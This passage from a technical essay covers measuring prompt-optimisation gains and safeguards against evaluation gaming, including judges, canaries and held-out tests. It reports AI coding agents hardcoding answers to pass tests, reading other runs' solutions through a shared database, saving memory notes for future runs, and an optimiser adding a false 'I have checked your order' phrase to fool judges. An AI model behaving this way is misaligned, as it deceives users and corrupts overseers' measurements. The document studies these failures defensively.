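$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This is roughly how far the measured rate tends to be from the rate over all cases of the same kind. Several of Wahi's test suites have 17 cases, and the largest has 100. The table below compares these two sizes at a pass rate of about 70%. The last column gives the Wilson interval, a standard 95% range for a proportion. It works reasonably well with small samples.

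| Result | One case is worth | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 17 | 5.9 points | 11.1 points | 47% to 87% |
| 70 of 100 | 1 point | 4.6 points | 60% to 78% |

The difference between two prompts' scores carries the uncertainty of both. If each prompt is tested on a separate set of 100 cases, the standard error of the difference is about 6.5 points. Each prompt would need about 670 cases for a 5-point gain to equal two standard errors.

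Running both prompts on the same cases is more efficient, because cases with the same result under both cancel out, leaving only those the edit fixed or broke. If the edit had no real effect, each of these changed cases would be equally likely to go either way. Suppose an edit fixes six of the shop's new conversations and breaks none. Under the exact form of McNemar's test, the probability of a split at least that lopsided, in either direction, is $2 \times 0.5^6 \approx 0.03$. If the edit fixes twelve and breaks six, the net gain is the same but the probability is 0.24. This difference is a good reason to report both counts instead of only the net change.

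Repeated runs reduce one part of the uncertainty. Let $q$ be the probability that the system passes a given case. With $r$ runs of each of $n$ cases, the standard error becomes

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(q) + \frac{\text{mean of } q(1-q)}{r}\right)}$$

Only the second term shrinks with more runs. Suppose that, of 40 conversations, 24 always pass, 8 always fail and 8 pass half the time. If the shop runs the same prompt twice, the two pass rates typically differ by about 5 points. Averaging ten runs on each side cuts that difference to 1.6 points, which makes a real effect on these 40 conversations much easier to see. But the uncertainty in the pass rate for conversations in general falls only from 7.2 points to 6.4. The shop needs more conversations to reduce it further, because most of it comes from which 40 were chosen.

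### Two small held-out tests

Wahi reports that the pass rate on the 100-case suite rose by 11.1 points on the 81 tuning cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out ones. He considers the similarity unlikely to be a coincidence, and this is the only result he would defend as generalising.

The gains are 9 of 81 tuning cases and 2 of 19 held-out cases. The two percentages are close, but the held-out rate can move only in steps of 5.3 points, and two cases is the step nearest to 11.1. Even if the new prompt broke nothing, two changed cases would both go the same way half the time by chance. When Wahi reran an unchanged suite, the result typically moved by up to one case. The result rules out a large drop on the held-out cases, but it is weak evidence of a gain.

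The same kind of judge also graded both groups. The cases are free-form contract edits, and each passes if a language model judges that the output satisfies a written assertion. A phrase that made the judge more likely to pass an output would have raised both scores. Wahi's other held-out sets contain four to eight cases, and he treats them as a rough warning of problems. He doesn't use held-out sets for suites of fewer than 20 cases.

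*I used autoresearch to improve my AGENTS.md, measured against real tasks* (bisonbear1, 2026) describes a smaller test, in which the author had OpenAI's Codex write eight versions of an AGENTS.md file and try them on five past tasks from the repository of Stet, a product the author develops. The seventh version looked best, but its gain did not hold on ten held-out tasks. Stet also scored the runs, so this is a vendor's anecdote about the need for the kind of measurement it sells.

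On the five tuning tasks, the seventh version passed the tests on one more task than the original file, with fewer tokens and tool calls. On the held-out tasks, test results were level, the average rating for correctness in code review fell by 0.20, and the agent used more tokens and tool calls. The rating for staying within the task's scope had already dropped by 0.28 on the tuning tasks, and it dropped by 0.49 on the held-out ones. As the author says, neither the gain nor the regression is reliable with so few tasks. But the author ran only the chosen version on the held-out tasks, so those results had no part in choosing it.

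### How held-out results leak

An optimiser can learn from held-out cases without reading them. Suppose it adds the rule "Treat revenue targets as violations", and the held-out pass rate rises. The rise is evidence of how the hidden cases label revenue targets. If the rate falls, the optimiser can reverse the rule. After many such tests, the prompt will contain rules that were kept because they suited those particular cases. Choosing the version with the best held-out score also favours versions whose scores were raised by chance, as any selection on a noisy score does.

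Wahi's loop checks the held-out pass rate after every round and raises a warning if the tuning score has risen but the held-out score has not. The warning is useful, but if someone stops the search or discards a version because of it, the held-out cases have influenced the final prompt. At about five rounds per run, the effect is probably small. A cleaner design reserves another batch of cases for one final comparison. If that comparison leads to another revision, the batch can then be used only for monitoring, and the next final test needs new cases, which a shop with steady traffic gets every week.

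Failure reports can leak much more information than a pass rate does. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) ran the autoresearch loop on 258 transcripts from an app that helps people memorise the Quran. The program had to identify which verses someone had recited, divide the transcript between them, and reject recordings that were not recitation. Its score was the sum of its error rates on these three tasks, so lower was better, and a program that did nothing scored 2.0. Claude Code (running Opus 4.8) and Codex (running GPT-5.5) each made three attempts, with a limit of 30 experiments or one hour.

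In the first study, the agents optimised their programs on the same transcripts used for the final score, and each failure report included the correct verse numbers. Codex's average error was 0.007, compared with 0.078 for Claude Code. But Codex's programs had between 19 and 41 verse numbers written directly into the code, while Claude Code's had none. The instructions did not forbid storing answers, and one of Codex's programs recognised a particular garbled transcript and returned the stored answer for it.

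Every verse number has six digits, so the researchers found the memorisation with a simple script that counted six-digit numbers in the code. The script is a good example of a second kind of evaluator, one that examines the program instead of its answers. It may have counted a few legitimate constants, but they cannot explain the difference between 0 and 41.

The second study made four changes at once. It held out 107 of the 258 transcripts, removed the correct answers from the failure reports, told the agents about the held-out set, and isolated each run. Codex's code no longer contained stored answers.

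| Average error in the second study | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning transcripts | 0.069 | 0.020 |
| Held-out transcripts, all three jobs | 0.121 | 0.251 |
| Held-out transcripts, without the rejection job | 0.121 | 0.085 |

A single mistake caused the reversal between the last two rows. Only two held-out recordings were not recitation, so accepting one of them raised one Codex program's error by 0.5. On the other two jobs, Codex did better and was more consistent, even though its scores worsened more between tuning and held-out transcripts. A large gap between those scores is a warning sign, but the better prompt or program is the one with the better held-out result.

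Askarbekuly and colleagues conclude that memorisation vanished "with one paragraph of disclosure". Their design can't show this, because any of the other three changes may have mattered more, and elsewhere they say that the changes would have to be tested separately. They also replaced the app's hand-built program with the best agent-built one, which reduced held-out error from 0.760 to 0.079. Most of the old program's error again came from one recording that it should have rejected. Without the rejection task, the reduction is from 0.26 to 0.079, which is still large. The researchers acknowledge that they used the held-out scores to choose the best program, so 0.079 may slightly understate its error.

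Agents also shared information through unintended channels. One Codex run used a shared version-control database to read logs from the first study and another agent's unfinished solution. Claude Code twice saved notes for "future runs" in its persistent memory. The researchers discarded the contaminated attempts and gave each new run a fresh copy of the repository with no history or test data. They drew five rules from these incidents. Three concern leaks: keep correct answers out of failure reports, separate runs physically rather than by instruction, and check the agent's own memory and settings. The other two are to hold out data, and to fix hypotheses in advance and report each part of a score.

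### Held-out runs on the same tasks

A "held-out" test can also be weaker than a test on new cases. Johnson and Naimi (2026), in *When Agent Governance Helps*, tested governance prompts on CHI-Bench, a benchmark of 75 healthcare administration tasks. In each task, an agent works through a simulated case with 87 tools and a handbook of 1,290 documents. There are 25 tasks each on prior authorisation (requesting an insurer's approval for treatment), utilisation management (the insurer's side of such requests) and care management. A rubric then checks the state of the simulated systems, and the agent passes a task only if every required check passes.

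The main governance prompt was a general operating procedure of about 5,200 characters. Johnson and Naimi also tried a version of about 1,200 characters, and a single sentence that told the agent to re-read everything it wrote to the system to confirm that it had been saved. These are the results for Qwen3.6 35B, an open model, on 20 tasks:

| Text added | Tasks passed | Average partial credit |
|---|---|---|
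| None | 2 of 20 | 0.431 |
| Full procedure | 1 of 20 | 0.393 |
| Short procedure | 2 of 20 | 0.478 |
| One sentence | 4 of 20 | 0.590 |

The sentence could plausibly help, because the open models often took an action and moved on without checking that it had worked. But "doubled task success" here means two more tasks, and the researchers' paired test gives p ≈ 0.75. They call the result descriptive, yet their conclusion recommends the sentence as the most effective governance users can add to such models. Adding it takes little enough effort to be worth trying, but the evidence that it works is weak.

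In further work on prior authorisation with Claude Opus 4.8, the researchers added general modules on decision-making, then notes for each task that used the case's own policy and published standards to define finished work.

| Set-up for Opus 4.8 | Tasks passed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No added text | 6 of 25 (24%) | 12% to 43% |
| General procedure | 10 of 25 (40%) | 23% to 59% |
| Procedure and general modules | 12 of 25 (48%) | 30% to 67% |
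| Procedure, modules and task notes | 17 of 25 (68%) | 48% to 83% |
| The same, choosing from five attempts | 21 of 25 (84%) | 65% to 94% |

The 84% comes from making five attempts at each task and selecting one without consulting the answer key. That is a legitimate way to run a system, but it costs about five times as much. The other rows are based on only one attempt per task, so the fair comparison with the 24% baseline is 68%.

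Johnson and Naimi say that a "held-out board" confirmed the 68% result. For this test, they froze the prompt and the notes, registered the plan in advance, and ran the same 25 public tasks once more. This prevents them from reporting the luckiest of several runs, but it cannot show how the system would do on other tasks.

That matters because Johnson and Naimi had refined the task notes using graded failures on those 25 tasks. For example, they learned that answers had to use the billing codes written in the patient's chart rather than the codes a textbook would recommend. The notes never quoted the answer key, so the researchers call them "answer-blind". But the failed checks still revealed part of what the key required, much as the failure reports did in the Quran study. Johnson and Naimi accept that fresh tasks would be a stronger test.

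They also argue that the general text generalises, because the interval for the 48% result starts at 30%, above the 24% baseline. But the baseline is just as uncertain, and its interval reaches 43%, so the two intervals overlap. The general procedure had also changed during the study in response to failed tasks. The original instruction was to drive each case to its "correct terminal status", which seemed to make the agent more likely to submit requests it should have held back. A rewrite that listed denial, escalation and gathering more information as equally complete outcomes fixed one task that had kept failing and improved another. The researchers did not check whether the rewrite made the agent refuse cases it should have approved.

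Results from other models give better support for the general procedure on prior authorisation. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi 2.7-code each went from 3 passes to 8, gaining five tasks and losing none (two-sided p ≈ 0.06 for each). But GPT-5.6 Sol stayed at 7, and Fable 5 fell from 5 to 4. On utilisation management, the procedure cut Gemini's average partial credit by 0.248. Johnson and Naimi suggest that a procedure helps only when the model has spare capacity to follow it. They did not vary capacity directly, and two of the strongest models did not benefit, which shows that capacity alone is not enough.

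On care management tasks, Opus 4.8 passed 4 of 6 with the general procedure and 2 without it. The gain did not recur in larger tests on other models. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 2 of 24 tasks with the procedure and 6 without it, and Kimi passed none either way. The researchers now describe the six-task result as "small-sample optimism".

Later, a revision of the care-management notes raised Opus from 10 to 13 passes out of 25, gaining five tasks and losing two. In one of the gained tasks, the researchers found that the simulated patient had agreed to take part when it was supposed to refuse. The patient's decision varied between runs and determined much of what the agent did next, so the researchers withdrew the claimed gain. Running each task several times would have revealed this variation.

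In early care-management runs, a missing credential disabled the simulated patient, which kept scores near 0.27 regardless of the prompt. The 40% baseline in the final comparison comes from the benchmark's public results instead of the researchers' own set-up, so Opus's 56% with the general procedure may reflect differences in the set-up as well as the prompt.

### Finding which part of a prompt carries the gain

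Once a gain holds on new cases, it helps to know which instructions produced it. In *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?*, Nguyen, Tan and colleagues (2026) divided an agent's instructions into four parts: its role, its strategy for the task, the format of its actions, and rules for checking and correcting itself. They used GEPA to optimise the parts for Qwen2.5 7B, a small model, on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks.

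The test has many features of a sound design. The 134 test tasks were separate from the 30 development tasks, the simulator itself determined success, and the baseline was an agent with no added instructions. The budget column below counts rollouts.

| What GEPA optimised | Budget | Test tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 86 of 134 (64%) |
| The whole prompt as one text | 64 | 86 of 134 (64%) |
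| All four parts in turn | 64 | 88 of 134 (66%) |
| Self-correction rules only | 32 | 102 of 134 (76%) |
| Self-correction rules only | 64 | 97 of 134 (72%) |

The 32-rollout search for self-correction rules fixed 22 tasks and broke 6 (p = 0.0046). The result remains significant after correcting for testing four parts separately. Optimising any other part alone gained at most four tasks. The useful rules were not to repeat an action that had done nothing, to open closed containers before taking things from them, to check that an object was in hand before placing it, and to stop after reaching the goal. None of them mentions a particular task, so they would plausibly carry over to other tasks.

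The size of the gain is less certain. The 64-rollout search fixed 21 tasks and broke 10, a net gain of 11 that falls just short of significance (p = 0.07). In further experiments with a larger budget, optimising the self-correction rules gained only about 7 tasks. The 16-task gain is the largest of the three, so the typical gain is probably smaller.

The search over all four parts failed because 16 rollouts per part were too few for GEPA to test and accept even one new version. According to the paper, every part stayed empty. The resulting prompt was therefore identical to the baseline, yet it passed two more tasks. The same empty prompt passed 90 tasks in the larger-budget experiments. The results were not fully repeatable, even though the researchers had set the model to choose its most likely output every time.

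On WebShop, a simulated shopping task, GEPA found no edit worth keeping, even when it spent all 64 rollouts on self-correction rules. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to a lack of recurring mistakes that a general rule could fix.

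## Safeguards inside the optimisation loop

A test on new cases comes after the search, when a bad rule may already be in the prompt. Other safeguards act during the search, on the judge, the optimiser or each candidate. Much of the published detail comes from Wahi's field report, which describes PROCTOR, a loop he built in response to his earlier failures.

### Reasons before scores

The judge must be ready to score the first candidate, so improving it is the earliest safeguard. Wahi spent six rounds on the judge that rates code repositories from 1 to 5. In each round, he ran a version of the judge's prompt on all 54 repositories and compared its ratings with the reference ratings.

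| Round | Version of the judge's prompt | Exact matches | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 of 54 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions of each score, to reduce leniency | 24 of 54 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score caps for memory leaks in backend code | 25 of 54 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 of 54 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score caps for event subscriptions left open | 23 of 54 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
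| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 of 54 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

Four rounds of rubric changes did not improve agreement. In round 6, Wahi kept the rubric unchanged but had the judge write its reasons before its score instead of after, and agreement rose from 42.6% to 51.9%. A language model generates each token based on the ones before it, so a score that comes first cannot draw on the written reasons, and the model tends to produce reasons that fit the score it has already given.

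The change takes almost no effort, so builders may as well make it, but the evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look. The new format rated only five more repositories correctly than round 5 did, and three more than the original rubric. Even if it corrected five of round 5's ratings and spoiled none, McNemar's test would give p ≈ 0.06. The fall in average error is a better sign because it reflects the size of every error.

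The reference ratings are also a problem, because a model supplied 39 of the 54. The judge may have moved closer to that model's ratings than to a person's. Engineers rated the 15 repositories used for tuning, and the judge matched 12 of those ratings (80%). If it kept all 12 matches, it matched only 16 of the model's 39 ratings (41%). Overfitting could explain that gap, but so could a difference between how the engineers and the model rated repositories.

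Wahi concludes that a fixed output order constrains a judge even when the wording of a rubric does not. His next design, which he has not yet tested, splits the judge into four roles: one lists the facts, one argues for a high score, one argues against it, and one decides. A confirmed memory leak would cap the robustness score at 2. He presents such caps as the kind of constraint that had worked, but the caps in rounds 3 and 5 had not raised agreement. Caps might work better if code applied them, since the gains in Santander's banking experiment similarly came from taking clear-cut decisions away from the model.

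### Panels of judges

Builders often use several judges and take a majority vote, in the hope that one judge's mistakes will be outvoted. This works well only if the judges make different mistakes. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$ between their errors, their votes carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent votes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families as judges on 1,000 items that ask whether one sentence follows from another. The reference answer for each item was the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391) = 2.18$ independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the total above about 2.6 votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items,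 whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for its best judge. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But Kohli used the reference answers to identify the best judge, and a builder without them would not know which to pick. The average judge was right on only 67.5% of the items in the first dataset, so using the panel protects against an unlucky choice. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even with access to the correct answers.

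More accurate judges can share more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared panels on 400 answer pairs from RewardBench, a general test of judges, and 300 from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset.

| Panel | RewardBench: average judge | RewardBench: effective votes | RewardBench: majority | Safety: average judge | Safety: effective votes | Safety: majority |
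|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 2.8 | 70.5% | 65% | 2.3 | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 1.4 | 93.3% | 71% | 1.4 | 68.0% |
| Six frontier and five open models | 78% | 3.8 | 91.5% | 67% | 3.1 | 71.3% |

The three leading models come from different companies, yet on RewardBench they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. They were still the most accurate of these panels there, so more effective votes do not guarantee better verdicts. Hossain and colleagues give the same warning about their measure. On the safety pairs, the three models' majority vote was less accurate than the models were individually, on average, and the mixed panel did best. Its lead was only about 10 pairs out of 300, which is too small to justify choosing a panel.

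A gate must also not count each vote as a separate observation. If the refund shop has ten judges grade 40 conversations, it has 40 independent results, not 400. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, a test that treated votes as independent found a significant difference between two systems, but a test that counted each item once did not.

Neither study attached an optimiser to the panel. A panel should reduce the reward for exploiting one judge's quirk, since the other judges can outvote that judge, but an edit that exploits an error they all share still gets the full score. Nine judges without the log would probably all accept the refund shop's stock phrase. Wahi therefore recommends testing whether a trick that fools one judge also fools the rest.

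### Uncertainty estimates

Another option is to estimate how far to trust each verdict and pass the doubtful ones to a person. Wahi cites a 2025 study by Sheng and colleagues that puts conformal intervals around judges' scores. In the basic version, a builder compares the judge with human ratings on calibration cases, finds the margin that covers, say, 90% of the errors, and puts it around every new score. Kohli cites another 2025 method, Trust or Escalate, which uses a model's confidence to decide when a person should take over, with a provable guarantee.

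A conformal guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases, but an optimiser changes the answers being judged. Suppose the refund shop calibrates its judge on 200 replies, and the judge misscores the one that contains the stock phrase. A 90% interval can miss the correct score for that reply and still meet its guarantee. After the stock-phrase edit, every reply contains the phrase, so the guarantee no longer holds. Wahi leaves open how well uncertainty estimates identify the kinds of answer that a search finds.

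Disagreement within a panel is a simpler signal, but it misses shared errors. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of them. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. A shop that sent only split verdicts to staff would never review the unanimous mistakes.

### Separate roles

PROCTOR divides the work among four components. The Critic diagnoses the failed cases, the Optimizer drafts a patch, and the Teacher reviews it. These three models have no tools and start each round with no memory of earlier rounds. Only the Orchestrator can run tests and edit the prompt. The three models therefore cannot search the disk for stored answers, and the Optimizer cannot approve or apply its own patch.

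Models can share blind spots even when they have separate roles, and PROCTOR's components all run on one family of models. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested how often two agents both fail when one hands its work to the other. Code scored all 18,000 missions in the main experiment. When two copies of Mistral Small 24B worked as a pair and at least one failed, both failed 90.0% of the time. Using a different model for the second agent significantly reduced this dependence. Choosing that model from a different vendor made no significant further difference.

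Some of the 90% may come from the second agent inheriting the first one's mistakes, so the drop after the substitution is the stronger evidence. The agents also weren't reviewing prompt edits, but it still makes sense to run the reviewer on a different model from the optimiser, and this adds little compute. On Wahi's 100-case suite, diagnosing, drafting and reviewing a patch took about 15,000 tokens, while running the tests took about 45 million.

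### Edit limits and format checks

Before the Teacher sees a patch, code runs four checks on it. A failed check is final, whatever any model thinks of the patch.

| Check | Rejects a patch if | Can still let through |
|---|---|---|
| Example limit | It adds more than one example | An example that paraphrases a tuning case |
| Edit limit | It has more than two instruction edits, or more than five if the Critic has called for restructuring | One edit that replaces a whole section |
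| Tool scan | It tells the system to read files, browse, run commands or call outside services | The same request in wording that is not on the list |
| Format check | The patched prompt no longer parses, or its required output format has changed | A change of meaning in the same format |

These checks are predictable and take little compute, but they test only the form of an edit. The refund shop's stock-phrase edit and its rule about order 4471 would both pass, because each is one short instruction with no example. The tool scan also suits only systems that should work without tools. It would reject an instruction to query the order system first, which might be the shop's best repair for missing look-ups.

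Small edits can add up over many rounds, so Wahi recommends in his later paper recording the prompt's total length, the cumulative change and any reuse of test material. He also recommends measuring how the system's answers change on a separate set of cases.

The limits enforced in code also need to appear in the optimiser's instructions. PROCTOR's written instructions allowed four edits and three examples per round, but the code allowed only two edits and one example. The code rejected two patches for exceeding its example limit, which the instructions had misstated. Taking both sets of limits from a single file would prevent this mismatch.

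### The acceptance rule and the 13 rejections

Let $M(p')$ be 1 if the candidate $p'$ passes all the mechanical checks and 0 if it fails any. Let $T(p')$ be 1 if the Teacher approves it. PROCTOR applies the patch only if

$$M(p') \wedge T(p') = 1$$

The gate's second step is the rerun of the tuning cases, with its condition that $\hat{J}(p') \ge \hat{J}(p)$.

The Teacher can block a patch that passed the checks but cannot override a failure. If the score falls, the Critic examines the newly failed cases and the Optimizer attempts a repair. After three unsuccessful attempts, the Orchestrator restores the old prompt.

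Wahi's log gives a reason for each of the 13 rejections and reversals.

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| The score fell when the tuning cases ran again | 6 |
| The patch told the system to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The patch had too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder replaced the judge's rubric | 1 |
| The system passed a canary case | 1 |

The Teacher had approved all six patches that lowered the score. One of them cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%, which is consistent with a drop from eight passing cases to three in the nine-case suite. The Teacher reads the text of a patch, and these six approvals are good evidence that reading the text is a poor way to predict a patch's effect.

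The log gives less support to PROCTOR's more specialised checks. Rerunning the tests, which most optimisers do anyway, accounts for six of the 13 events. Another two came from the mismatched example limits, and a human audit probably found the placeholder. That leaves three tool instructions and one canary. The log omits the Teacher's rejections, the bad patches that got through and any good ones the checks blocked, so it cannot be used to measure the gates' accuracy.

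Wahi wants to demote the judge from "oracle to advisor", but his rule only partly does this. In the contract suites, a judge decides whether each free-form answer passes, so it still determines $\hat{J}$. Code compares the two pass rates reliably but cannot correct errors in them. An edit like the stock phrase passes the mechanical checks and raises the score, so only the Teacher can stop it.

Wahi concedes that the Teacher has the weaknesses of any judge and reads text written to persuade it. Retries add to the problem because the Optimizer may revise a rejected patch up to three times and retains the Teacher's objections between attempts. A patch that passes on the third attempt may be better, or it may only suit this Teacher's preferences. Limiting the number of attempts reduces this risk but does not remove it.

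### Memorised rules and legitimate specific ones

The Teacher also has to check whether a rule will hold beyond the tuning cases. It looks for passages of about ten or more words copied from a case, and for identifiers that appear in only one case. It should therefore reject the rule about order 4471. Both searches are simple text matching, so code could do them more consistently than a model.

Banning all specific details would go too far, because the assistant needs some of them, such as the refund shop's 30 days and £200. Wahi's test is whether the rule would still be correct if someone replaced every test case.

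Suppose the optimiser adds the rule "Pass refunds on electrical goods above £150 to a member of staff." The rule is legitimate if this limit comes from the shop's written policy. But if the optimiser inferred the limit from three failed conversations that happened to involve electrical goods above £150, it has memorised a coincidence. The wording is the same in both cases, so the only way to tell them apart is to check where the limit came from.

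Wahi concludes that no mechanical check can make this decision. A builder could still require the optimiser to cite a policy passage for every number it adds, and have a program confirm that the passage exists and contains the number. A reviewer would then only have to judge whether the passage applies.

PROCTOR has stricter requirements for examples, because copying a test case into the prompt is the easiest way to memorise it. An example must replace all names, identifiers and dates with placeholders, and it must rebuild the situation instead of quoting the case. It must then state the principle and show one action that breaks it and one that follows it. Such an example is hard for an optimiser to write for a case with no general principle behind it.

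### Canary cases

A canary case is a test case that a system can pass only by cheating. Wahi got the idea from the faulty contract case about a full stop, which exposed the agents that copied stored answers. PROCTOR now plants such cases deliberately, and a pass triggers an audit before anyone relies on the score. A canary can reveal a leaked answer even if it leaked through a route that nobody had thought to block.

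A pass on a canary can also result from coincidence, a badly written case or a scoring bug, so it is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove cheating. A system that copies only some of the answers might fail the canary and escape notice. Wahi advises measuring how often canaries miss leaks and raise false alarms, but he gives no such figures, and the evidence in his report is essentially that one accidental case.

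He also advises keeping canaries out of the main quality score. They should stay out of the failure reports as well. If PROCTOR's Critic saw a failed canary among the tuning cases, the Optimizer might write a rule to pass it. The prompt would then contain a bad rule, and the canary would falsely indicate a leak.

The refund shop could detect the stock phrase with a different kind of canary from those used for leaked answers, which would miss it. The shop could switch off the order records for one conversation and award a pass only if the assistant says it has confirmed the order in the records and then promises a refund. An honest assistant would fail this test because it would have to say that it could not check. An assistant that uses the stock phrase would claim to have checked, and if it then promised the refund, the judge would pass it and trigger the alarm.

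### Qualixar's drift monitor

PROCTOR's checks deal with individual patches. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Qualixar OS*, describes a monitor that follows the judges over time. Qualixar OS, released in April 2026, is a platform for running teams of AI agents, with judges that can send work back for the system to redesign. For each judge, the monitor compares the recent distribution of scores, $P_t$, with a reference distribution, $P_0$, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

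$$\text{JSD}(P_0 \| P_t) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(P_0 \| M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(P_t \| M), \qquad M = \frac{P_0 + P_t}{2}$$

Here $D_{KL}$ is the KL divergence. If the result exceeds 0.877, the judge temporarily loses its vote. If at least half the judges exceed it at the same time, the system recalibrates them all.

That threshold seems far too high. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence runs from 0 to 1, and a judge whose pass rate jumped from 2% to 98% would reach only 0.86. With natural logarithms, the maximum is 0.69, so the monitor could never act. Bhardwaj attributes the figure to his earlier framework, *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (2026), but there $\Theta$, his symbol for the threshold, stands for a reliability index on which higher is better. That framework leaves drift thresholds to be set for each deployment, and it measures drift in agents' actions instead of judges' scores.

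A second module looks for signs of Goodhart's law. One of its alarms is meant to flag outputs that judges disagree about sharply, since these may be exploiting just one judge. But the alarm triggers when the entropy of the verdicts falls below 0.3, and entropy is zero when all the judges agree and rises as they diverge. With five judges, a four-to-one split already gives 0.50 using natural logarithms, so only unanimous verdicts would trigger the alarm.

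The paper reports no test of whether either module detects a drifting judge or an inflated score. Its evaluation consists mainly of software tests and 20 tasks, all of which the system solved. In a further trial of the self-improvement loop on ten tasks, the average score fell from 0.564 to 0.519 over three iterations, but the drop was not statistically significant. Bhardwaj treats this as a negative preliminary result.

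Even with a sensible threshold, the monitor could not distinguish a change in the judge from an improvement in the work, because the loop is supposed to raise the scores. A builder could separate the two by periodically having the judge regrade a fixed set of old answers. The system also cannot change the judging criteria without human approval. This safeguard looks more useful than the monitor, because it prevents the loop from raising its score by relaxing the criteria.

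### Human review of each edit

A person can also review each edit before it takes effect. A reviewer who knows the subject can spot copied case details, a deleted rule or a new instruction that makes no sense. In the refund shop, an employee who read "Begin every reply with: I have checked your order in our records" would probably ask whether the assistant had checked, and so stop an edit that the mechanical checks and the judge both accept.

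A reviewer cannot reliably predict how the model will respond to an edit. In Wahi's tests without tools, four cases timed out because the system kept trying to open a reference file. The Optimizer added an instruction not to do this, which would have looked fine to anyone who read it on its own, but two of the cases still timed out. The section already opened with an emphatic order to read the file, and the model acted on that order before it reached the new instruction. All four cases passed after the Optimizer moved almost the same instruction to the top and stated that it took priority.

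Wahi therefore treats reviewing a patch and reviewing the resulting answers as separate assessments. A reviewer should see the edit within the full prompt, along with the cases whose results changed. For the stock-phrase edit, those cases are six conversations that now pass, and their logs show that the assistant never looked up the order in any of them.
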